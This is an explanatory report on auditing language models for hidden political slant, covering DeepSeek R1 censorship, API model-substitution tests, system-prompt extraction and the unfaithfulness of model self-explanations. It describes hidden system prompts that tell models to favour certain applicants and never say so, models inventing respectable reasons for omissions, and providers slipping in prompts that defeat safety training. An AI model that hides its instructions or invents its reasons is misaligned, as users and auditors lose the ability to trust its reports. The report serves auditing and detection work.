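The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for V3.1 as 5% in English and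 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models, and says that the weights ran locally. The US government is hardly neutral, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the result is consistent with the university researchers' work.

These percentages are far lower than the near-total censorship Naseh and colleagues report in *R1dacted*, largely because the two studies measure different things. CAISI's score, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), is the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with. An answer that repeats one official claim and ignores four others could count as fully censored in *R1dacted* but score only 20% with CAISI.

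The language of the prompt also matters, so an audit in English alone can miss much of a slant. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found the same tendency in a different set of models: six of eight that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese.

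### Why did Amazon's copy answer normally?

Neither the language nor the choice of subjects can explain the gap between DeepSeek's service and Amazon's, because both answered the same questions.

The judge's median deviation of 0 doesn't rule out censorship, because the median could still be 0 if just under half the answers were censored and the rest were ordinary. But censorship that widespread should have raised the average distance. If 40 of the Amazon version's 100 answers had been as unusual as those from DeepSeek's service, its average distance would have been around 0.039, not 0.0286. A few answers could still have been censored, but not at anything near the rates in *R1dacted*.

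That leaves the way Amazon ran the model, or which model it ran. *R1dacted* found large differences in censorship within the DeepSeek family. It put 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and V3 censored about 13% of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and which have "R1" in their names, censored 0.3% or less. R1-1776, a version that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship, censored none. These figures overstate how much more R1 censors than the other models, since the team had kept only prompts that R1 censored, but they do show that the name "DeepSeek" is a poor guide to what answers to expect.

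If Amazon ran the original R1, its settings may have made the difference. R1's censored answers came without its usual reasoning, so the way a host formats the conversation before passing it to the model could plausibly matter. A system prompt could also matter. Arbabi and Kerschbaum didn't run the downloaded weights, so their study can't show which of these explanations is right. The answers are probably from the first half of 2025, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) had already described the same China and US comparisons in *Relative Bias*. Either host may have changed its setup since.

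R1's censorship most likely comes from both the model and DeepSeek's service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes it partly to learned behaviour that retraining can reduce, and partly to filters around DeepSeek's official app. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found direct evidence of a check on the official service, which sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Amazon's customers weren't subject to that check, and something about Amazon's version apparently also kept the model's learned censorship from showing. Arbabi and Kerschbaum are right that a model's behaviour depends on where it runs, but their result doesn't show that DeepSeek's service is the source of the censorship. A downloaded copy of R1 may not give the same answers as Amazon's version.

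A better test would put the same 100 questions in the same week to DeepSeek's service, Amazon's service and a copy of R1 that the auditors run themselves. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) shows how to set up such a copy. CAISI ran a later DeepSeek model on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published benchmark results to rule out configuration errors. The auditors would also need to run their copy without the system prompt to separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

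The result would matter to anyone who builds on R1. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions in the software around a model apply only to that provider's service. A history tutor built on the downloaded weights would therefore run without DeepSeek's filter, but it might still give the stock answers about Taiwan.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A slant that is clearly in the weights may have come from the text used in initial training or from post-training. Developers of open models often release both a base model, which has had only the initial training, and a chat model, which has also had post-training. Comparing the two can show when the slant appeared.

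Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs from three Western and four Chinese companies. They wrote 79 short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and each side blames the other. The model had to choose which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. To avoid mistaking habits such as always picking A for political bias, they swapped the countries' positions and roles, and also asked which had acted less justifiably. Their main results use the 31 stories for which the chosen country usually changed when the question was reversed.

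They measured each preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The model was trained largely on Chinese text, but it showed no significant preference for China until after post-training.

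The other companies' models give weaker support. All three Western models moved against China in post-training. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, and the fourth, Yi, moved slightly against it. Six of the seven shifts therefore fit the claim that models lean towards their makers' countries, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also takes the size of the shifts into account gives p = 0.032. With seven companies, the evidence for the claim is suggestive at most. The Western models' common direction is still a concrete reason to worry about a baseline group made up mainly of Western systems.

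Bladon and Bent also tried to correct Qwen with the system prompt "Answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved." Its preference for China fell by 56% when they asked who had acted more justifiably, and by 36% when they asked who had acted less justifiably. An ordinary instruction from a host can therefore hide a good part of a trained-in bias without removing it. This makes it more plausible that something in Amazon's setup affected R1.

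The study's title overstates its evidence. Comparing the two versions can distinguish a slant learned from the initial text from one that entered during post-training, but it cannot show that anyone chose the slant. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that training for helpfulness or caution could shift a model's slant on countries as a side effect. A few examples might be enough to cause a shift. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. A developer that trained a model on another model's output could introduce such censorship without noticing.

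A neutral score also doesn't prove that the base model had no preference. A base model isn't tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, so post-training may partly reveal a leaning that was already there. The base version of Mistral's model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04%, which makes its score nearly meaningless. Qwen's base model nearly always chose A or B, so its result is more convincing.

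An auditor must also check that the two versions are successive stages of the same model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the weights of OLMo 2, an open model, at different stages. The chat version closely matched a late checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) but barely resembled the main base model that its developer had released. An auditor who compared the chat version with that base model would have mistaken differences that arose elsewhere for effects of post-training.

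The study doesn't show where R1's censorship came from, because Bladon and Bent dropped DeepSeek's model and deliberately left out subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. The low rate for DeepSeek-V3 in *R1dacted* is only tentative evidence that most of the censorship arrived when DeepSeek turned that line of models into R1, because V3 ran on Azure, which may have changed its answers just as Amazon may have changed R1's. Comparing the stages properly would require running both models on the same machine with the same settings.

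## How do auditors check which model is running and whether it has changed?

The comparison of DeepSeek-R1 on two services did not establish whether Amazon was running the same R1 as DeepSeek, so an auditor who compares hosts has to check that the models match. An auditor who compares a service with its own past needs to know whether and when it changed. In both cases, the auditor tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

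*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models without the official regional restrictions. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of them found widespread differences from the official services and, at some endpoints, evidence that the model wasn't the advertised one. A researcher who used such a service to measure a model's political bias may therefore have tested a different model.

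### A permutation test by hand

Suppose an auditor scores answers to the rent-control question from 1 (favours tenants) to 7 (favours landlords). Four answers from March score 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four from April score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average has risen from 2 to 6.

If nothing changed between March and April, any four of the eight answers were equally likely to be the April ones. Of the 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose four answers from eight, only the split the auditor observed puts the four highest scores in April, and all the others give a smaller rise. Chance alone would produce a rise this large one time in 70, so p is about 0.014. An auditor who would have been just as interested in a fall must also count the split that puts the four lowest scores in April, which doubles p to about 0.029.

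This is a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. With larger samples there are too many splits to list, so a computer shuffles the labels at random, perhaps a thousand times. The auditor can also replace the difference in averages with any other measure of how much two groups of answers differ.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

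When a model's weights are public, the auditor can run them and compare the results with a commercial endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems, collects several answers to each, and calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

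Two answers to the same prompt count as similar if they have the same characters in the same positions. If both groups come from the same source, an answer resembles the other group as much as it resembles its own, and the MMD is close to zero. If the similarities within the groups are 0.30 and 0.34 and the similarity between them is 0.25, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. A permutation test can show how often chance would produce a value that large.

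Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantized some, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory and money. They gave others a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. One of the paper's authors co-founded Together AI, though Gao and colleagues state that the company did not see the results before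 publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

An endpoint can fail this test without being slanted. The prompts asked the model to continue text such as a Wikipedia article or a piece of code. When the team gave a Llama model some extra training on code, the test detected a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles, so a change made for one purpose can show up in unrelated outputs. Trivial differences can also cause a failure. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and when they restored it, the rate fell to 21%.

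### Providers that swap the model only some of the time

Zhu and colleagues designed their own test with a more evasive provider in mind, one that sends only some queries to a different model:

endpoint's answers = (1 − q) × claimed model + q × other model

Here q is the share of queries that go to the other model. Suppose 50% of the claimed model's answers favour landlords, 90% of the other model's do, and q is 10%. Then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54% of the endpoint's answers favour landlords. Chance could produce this 4-point gap even with 1,000 answers each from the endpoint and the claimed model.

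The share of prompts sent to the other model can also depend on the prompt. A provider could send only questions about elections to the other model, and an audit that used only coding questions would miss the substitution. The provider could also recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send those to the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues therefore use ordinary questions from real conversations and send each one to the endpoint only once. The auditor's own copy of the model answers the same question 100 times. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next words each chosen word was, then ranks the endpoint's score among the 100 reference scores. If the two models match, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 questions about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the range. A clearly uneven spread suggests that the endpoint is running something else.

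The team measured each test's average power as q went from 0 to 100%. When the other model was a heavily compressed (4-bit) version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. For a similarly compressed Llama model, they averaged 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect milder, 8-bit compression.

Both tests did much better when the provider had secretly added a system prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. The rank test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. The weights in that experiment were genuine, so an auditor can't tell from a failed test whether the provider swapped the model or added instructions to the right one. A pass is more helpful to someone comparing hosts, since it suggests that any difference in the weights or prompt is small, at least on the kinds of question tested.

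### When the weights are secret

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run a private copy of GPT or Claude, so Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the developer's official service as the reference. They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the most common picks differ from one model to another. The auditor sends each of five such prompts to the suspect service 50 times, then compares the frequencies of the answers with those in a stored record of 1,000 answers per prompt from the official service.

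The study covered 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four it examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Building the stored record cost at most $0.96 per model.

The same data can be used to estimate q, the share of requests answered by a substitute model. If the genuine model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers, a cheaper model picks it in 20%, and the suspect service picks it in 50%, then (1 − q) × 60% + q × 20% = 50%, so q is 25%. Miao and colleagues use all the prompts at once and find the substitute model and the value of q that best fit the answers. In their simulations, the estimate of q became more accurate as the number of requests grew. The calculation assumes that the provider treats test questions like any others, which may not hold because a request to choose a colour,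 repeated 50 times, is easy to recognise.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, added tools or other changes to the service. With some models, even a minor change of settings caused a failure.

### Watching one endpoint over time

An auditor with no trusted copy of the model can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This takes repeated testing, so cost matters more. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using prompts for which two words are practically tied as the most likely output. The answer to such a prompt flips between the two words even at temperature zero, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, the team sent many short random texts three times each and kept those that produced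 more than one answer. Each later check uses only five of these prompts, asked three times each, and needs only the first word of each answer.

The study reports accuracy as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In trials on small open models, the method reached 0.9, with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also used only outputs, a version of Gao and colleagues' test, needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

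Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. The method doesn't work on every endpoint, since a separate search of 131 endpoints found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of them.

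In *Don't Change My View*, the auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of open questions, several times each, and repeats them later. The questions cover a sensitive topic because a one-word change in a reply to random text doesn't show whether the chatbot's politics have changed. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. The auditor averages the vectors for each period and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. A permutation test then shuffles the "before" and "after" labels separately within each question. The p-value is the share of shuffles that make the two averages at least as dissimilar as the real ones.

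The study simulated a company steering its chatbot by adding slanted text to system prompts. One addition in the religious experiment began "You are a Christian who believes in the divinity of Jesus". The conspiracy prompts were meant to be harder to detect. They instructed the model to believe in a particular theory but not to mention this, and the test questions covered only general politics. For Grok 4, the study compared xAI's published system prompt with a version rewritten with a conservative Christian outlook. The significance threshold was p < 0.05 throughout.

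| Experiment | Model | Altered prompts detected | False alarms on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

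These figures show that the test can detect an altered system prompt, but not that it can distinguish an ideological change from a harmless one, because every prompt in the comparison group was unchanged. A fairer trial would have included harmless edits, such as a request for shorter answers. The paper acknowledges that the method is so sensitive that even a typo in a system prompt can set it off. An auditor who gets an alarm still has to read the answers, and should run the same test on a control topic, as when comparing hosts.

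The test can also miss a change, because it compares only averages. If a new prompt makes half the answers more left-wing and the other half more right-wing, the average may hardly move.

### False alarms

A test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. An auditor who tests 20 topics every week will get an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week, or about 50 a year, even if the company never changes its chatbot. If the topics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

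The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of topics, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance of any false alarm in a week is then at most 5%. But a stricter threshold requires more answers. With four answers before and four after, p cannot be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014, so the test would miss even the largest change. The auditor needs at least six before and six after, which lowers the minimum p to 1/924, or about 0.001.

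That still leaves two or three false alarms a year for as long as the monitoring continues. To deal with this, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, combine evidence over time. Their system sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, compares the answers with an earlier set using a permutation test, and combines the p-values into a running total. This is like betting at fair odds against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, someone who starts with $1 has at most a one in twenty chance of reaching $20, however long they keep betting. The auditor can therefore check as often as they like and raise the alarm only when the total passes a fixed level.

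However, the system takes longer to detect small changes. In trials, it detected a new model, a compressed model or different software at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Identifying a model from ordinary conversation

Many of these tests require an endpoint that lets the auditor set the temperature or repeat a prompt hundreds of times, and the chatbot on the property website may allow neither. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* instead uses ordinary chats, in which a small language model plays the customer and talks to the target about everyday matters such as customer support problems.

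The study's 98% accuracy in naming the underlying model came from a classifier trained on word choice, punctuation and similar features of style. It could usually distinguish even the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. However, the classifier chose among only six models, and its training data included labelled conversations with all of them. If the property website ran a seventh model, the classifier would presumably name the most similar of the six.

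Nobody can collect examples of every possible system prompt, so the study trained a second network to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same prompt. In the main test, the non-matching pairs used the same model with different prompts, none of which were in its training data. The score of 0.768 given earlier is the AUC for a single pair of conversations. This means that, given one matching pair and one non-matching pair, the network would rate the matching pair as more alike about 77% of the time.

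Even with 50 conversations per agent, when its AUC reached 0.943, the network made many mistakes. At one reported threshold, it recognised 76% of matching agents and wrongly matched 7% of different ones. An auditor using that threshold to watch for changes would wrongly flag an unchanged chatbot about a quarter of the time. A more lenient threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

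The method also distinguished between five airlines' customer-service chatbots, with an AUC of up to 0.927 after the researchers removed the airlines' names, the flight details and the opening turn. The researchers didn't know which models or prompts the airlines used, so the difference could lie in any component of the chatbots.

Together, the two tools can narrow the search. If the classifier identifies the same model behind two property websites but the network detects a difference between their agents, something one of the websites added is a likely cause. That could be a prompt or, for example, software that rewrites the answers. The network was not trained to distinguish between these, because the pairs it learned from differed only in their prompts.

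### Recognising a slant from labelled examples

An auditor who already knows what kind of slant to look for can train a classifier to recognise it. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, built 100 assistants with different system prompts. Half had a sentence telling them to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches" when giving advice, and the other half had a neutral sentence. The team asked every assistant neutral questions, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin, and measured how far apart their answers were. It then trained a classifier on some of the assistants and tested it on the rest.

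With one question, the classifier was right 61% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Its accuracy rose to 75% with ten questions and 96% with 100. A single sentence in a prompt can therefore be detected, but only from many answers.

A second experiment used 120 assistants for an invented company. Half could search only public documents, while the others could also search confidential files on finance, staff or both. The classifier reached 83% with one question and 99% with ten. Confidential documents seem to have been easier to detect than the prompt because they gave the assistants different facts to report, whereas the prompt only changed their preferences.

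The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled examples. To audit the property website, someone would have to build or find dozens of assistants known to have a pro-property instruction and dozens known to lack one. All the slanted prompts in the experiment also contained the same sentence, so the accuracy might be lower for a company that expressed the idea differently. The classifier also recognises a slant in the answers without distinguishing whether it comes from the prompt or from training.

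### From a date to a cause

An auditor who detects a change learns roughly when it happened, but not which component changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts AI models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The model and its instructions had not changed. Accidents can also look like partial substitution. Chauvin and colleagues point to infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet went undetected for weeks.

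A date is also of little use if an endpoint keeps changing. When Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies' copies of Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's copy detected a change, while checks of the copy run by Moonshot, the model's developer, detected none.

For a stable endpoint, the auditor can compare the date of a change with changelogs, release notes and any system prompts the company publishes, as Chauvin and colleagues did with Together AI's changelog. Running a neutral test, such as picking numbers, alongside the rent-control questions also helps. If both sets of answers change in the same week, the cause probably affects the whole service, such as a new model, a rewritten prompt or different hardware. If only the rent-control answers change, a cause specific to that subject is more likely, such as a filter or new search results. A short instruction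 about property could also be the cause, because it might barely affect how the model picks numbers.

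## Can a model's own account or its extracted system prompt be trusted?

A tenant who suspects the property website's assistant of favouring landlords could ask it why it does so, or ask to see its instructions. Both questions are easy to ask, but either can produce a convincing false answer. A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what caused it, and an extracted system prompt is better because other people can check it.

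### Reasons the model leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that reasoning mentions the details that change the models' decisions. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, three tasks: choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university.

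For each task, the researchers gave another language model 30 sample applications and had it propose details that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's sex, religion or formality of writing. They then had a model write two versions of each application that differed, as far as possible, only in one such detail. They tested most details on hundreds or thousands of pairs.

Only the pairs with different decisions show an influence. Suppose the two versions get different decisions in 100 of 1,000 loan applications, with only the woman's version approved in 65 and only the man's in 35. If sex made no difference, the split should be close to 50–50. McNemar's test statistic is (65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 9, a value that chance would exceed about three times in 1,000. The gap in approval rates is (65 − 35) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. Because the study tested dozens of details on each model,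 it used a stricter threshold, which even this result would not have met.

The researchers also dropped any detail that was cited as a factor in the reasoning for more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. That left 52 hidden biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. In the interview task, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people.

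In one pair of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. It rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, treating the income as a sign of possible fraud, but approved the one that described him as African American, treating the same income as strong. Ethnicity shifted this model's approval rate by 6 percentage points, yet its reasoning cited ethnicity in under 2% of the cases where the decision flipped.

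Some pairs may have differed in more than the intended detail. A quality check rejected 42% of the proposed details for this reason, but it won't have caught every problem. Even so, the reasoning was a poor guide to what influenced the decisions.

The researchers also planted biases by giving Gemma 3 27B a system prompt with instructions to favour certain applicants and never mention this. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. It can therefore detect biases that come from a prompt as well as those from training, but an auditor can't use it to tell which kind it has found.

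### Asking the model afterwards

Asking a model directly isn't much more reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a thought into a model's private reasoning that gave it a reason to leave someone out of its answer. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted the thought that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Einstein usually disappeared from the list. They then asked the model why it had left him out. Across 50 such questions, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to 18%, 5% and 1%. The models mostly made up respectable reasons instead.

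A small case study in the same paper is closer to the tenant's situation. A model was ordered to leave out Abraham Lincoln. Its explanation cited the order when it was in the user's message, but cited historical criteria and didn't mention the order when it was in the system prompt.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other answer, without access to a record of how it reached the answer it is explaining. The wording of the question can therefore shape the explanation. In *BELLS-O* (2026), researchers asked a model about one choice in seven ways, and its explanations varied with the framing of the questions.

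Models may have some self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for each feature, then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The models' answers correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. But the models may have learned facts about their preferences in training without being able to observe their own decisions.

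*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for taking models' explanations of their own answers seriously. The researchers had other models predict how 18 models would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing the explanation of the original answer. With the explanation, the predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

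Even an accurate explanation would not show the tenant whether the model's reason, such as that rent control reduces supply, came from training or from the website's instructions. The tenant can still use the explanation to decide what to test. The model's reasoning may reveal more, if the service displays it. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, found that another model could often work out a secret instruction from the reasoning, especially if the instruction was harmful.

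### Extracted prompts and how they go wrong

A model can't look up its training, but it can copy out its system prompt because the prompt is in the text it receives. Extraction means getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt when the deployer hasn't published it. Hobbyists and researchers collect extracted prompts in public archives.

An extracted system prompt may be invented, because a model asked for its instructions can write plausible ones whether or not it has any. The model may also copy only part of a long prompt, or summarise it. Even a genuine prompt may be out of date. It may also apply only to one session, because services insert dates, locations and saved memories, and may use a different prompt for voice or web search.

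Repeating the extraction in separate sessions helps catch invented text, which tends to vary between attempts. It is less useful for catching omissions, because a model may leave out the same passage every time.

Comparing independent collections is a similar check. Lin and colleagues found another collection's version for 50 of the 88 prompts in their audit, and in 22 cases the best match overlapped by more than 70%. They measured overlap as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both texts. A low score doesn't prove that a text is fake, because one version may include material that another leaves out. One version of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters, and another, which included full descriptions of the model's tools, had 237,000. Even if the longer text contained all of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 2 × 102 / (102 + 237),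 or 60%. Collectors can also copy from each other, so a high score isn't conclusive either.

Comparing an extracted prompt with an official text is a stronger check. *Just Ask* (2026) did this for Grok 4.1 Fast, using the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published, and reports a similarity in meaning of 0.89. That is good evidence that the model didn't make the text up. But a single sentence can cause a slant, and a high overall score doesn't guarantee that the extracted prompt includes that sentence.

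*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared leaked and official prompts for five Claude models. Four of the leaked prompts contained between 76% and 94% of the official wording, and the fifth contained 38%. The leaked prompts were also 6.6 times as long on average, mostly because they included instructions about tools. This additional text, about 17,000 words on average, can't be checked against the official prompts. Official prompts can also fail to match the live service, as some of xAI's published prompts have.

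Leaked texts are particularly unreliable for dating a change. Anthropic's official prompts for its Sonnet models changed by about 1,300 words per release, counting additions and deletions. In one collection of leaked Claude prompts, the figure was about 15,000. Much of that difference is probably because some leaks captured more text than others. An auditor could therefore mistake an old instruction for a new one if an earlier leak missed it.

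### Replaying the prompt

The most informative check is to run the extracted prompt on the same underlying model and see whether the bias returns. This is possible if the auditor knows which model the service uses and can rent or download it. The auditor should also run the model without the prompt, and again with the prompt minus only the suspect sentence.

Suppose 80% of the property website's answers about rent control favour landlords. In the replay, 79% favour them with the extracted prompt, 52% with no prompt, and 53% when the auditor deletes only the sentence about staying positive about property investment. That sentence then accounts for nearly all of the slant the prompt adds in the replay.

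If the live service is slanted, the replay has four possible results:

| With the extracted prompt | Without it | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted | Balanced | The prompt can produce the slant on this model |
| Slanted | Slanted | The model has a slant that doesn't need the prompt |
| Balanced | Balanced | The replay lacks something that the live service has |
| Balanced | Slanted | The prompt counteracts the model's slant, so the live service probably uses other text or adds something else |

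A successful replay shows that the text is enough to produce the slant. It doesn't prove that the live service uses that text, because a different instruction or a filter could have the same effect. The run without the prompt checks for a trained-in slant, because a model that has one could invent a prompt that expresses it, and the replay would then seem to confirm that the prompt was real.

A failed replay has more possible explanations, so it doesn't rule out the system prompt as the source of the bias. The extracted text may lack the crucial sentence, or the service may use another version of the model, different settings, or documents that the auditor doesn't have.

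The auditor can also compare the replay's answers to ordinary questions with the live service's, to see whether the two behave alike in general. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to detect stolen prompts. It measured whether a suspect's answers were closer to the original's than answers under an unrelated prompt were. The average AUC was 0.876 when both prompts ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones, so the replay should use the same model as the live service.

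A close match still doesn't show that the text is complete. In one of the study's tests, noisy imitations of extracted prompts matched the original better than careful paraphrases did, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.886. A mismatch can also mislead, because a missing instruction about style could make an otherwise accurate text look wrong. On a task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance.

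### What the collected prompts contain

AISPA, an audit by Lin and colleagues, is the most detailed look at whether such prompts serve users. A language model first marked passages that might protect or harm users in eight areas, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. Six trained annotators checked its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed. The audit excluded instructions that merely make a product work, and it covered only the wording of the prompts, not their effect on the answers.

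The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions in 88 products. The results section reports 2,420 labels (2,346 protective and 74 problematic) on 1,818 separate passages. At least one protective instruction appeared in 87 products (98.9%), but only 21 products covered all eight areas. Problematic instructions appeared in 34 products (38.6%, which the abstract rounds to 40%). One told the model to work personal information into its replies "without explanation". The experts set aside another 44 labels as borderline, including some for instructions to avoid "woke" answers.

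The leaked and published texts behind these figures came from six collections on GitHub. Products with easily extracted prompts are probably over-represented. Any problematic instructions missing from the texts would make the 38.6% too low. For 38 of the 88 prompts, the researchers found no second copy and had to rely on the collectors' checks. More complete leaks may also explain part of the growth in prompt length found in the audit. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts before release, which would avoid these problems.

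Most of a typical prompt has nothing to do with opinions. Patsakis and colleagues sorted the text of 407 prompts from 62 companies and classed 58% of the words as instructions about tools and procedures and 5% as about safety. These shares are rough, because their automatic sorting was right in only 35 of 48 sample passages. But someone looking for the source of a slant may have to find one sentence among thousands of words about file formats and search tools.

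### Why a harmless prompt does not clear the deployer

Even if the auditor extracts the property website's prompt, confirms every word, and finds nothing about landlords or rent, the website may still be responsible for the slant, because the service could add more instructions in only some conversations. The collection that Patsakis and colleagues studied includes fragments of this kind, such as extra text for voice mode.

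The prompt may also be a template with blanks that software fills in for each user. The website could have a blank for "regional guidance" and insert a landlords' association's talking points only for users in cities about to vote on rent control. An auditor elsewhere would extract a harmless prompt that was accurate for that session. Documents from the search step or a filter on the answers can also create a slant without leaving any trace in the system prompt.

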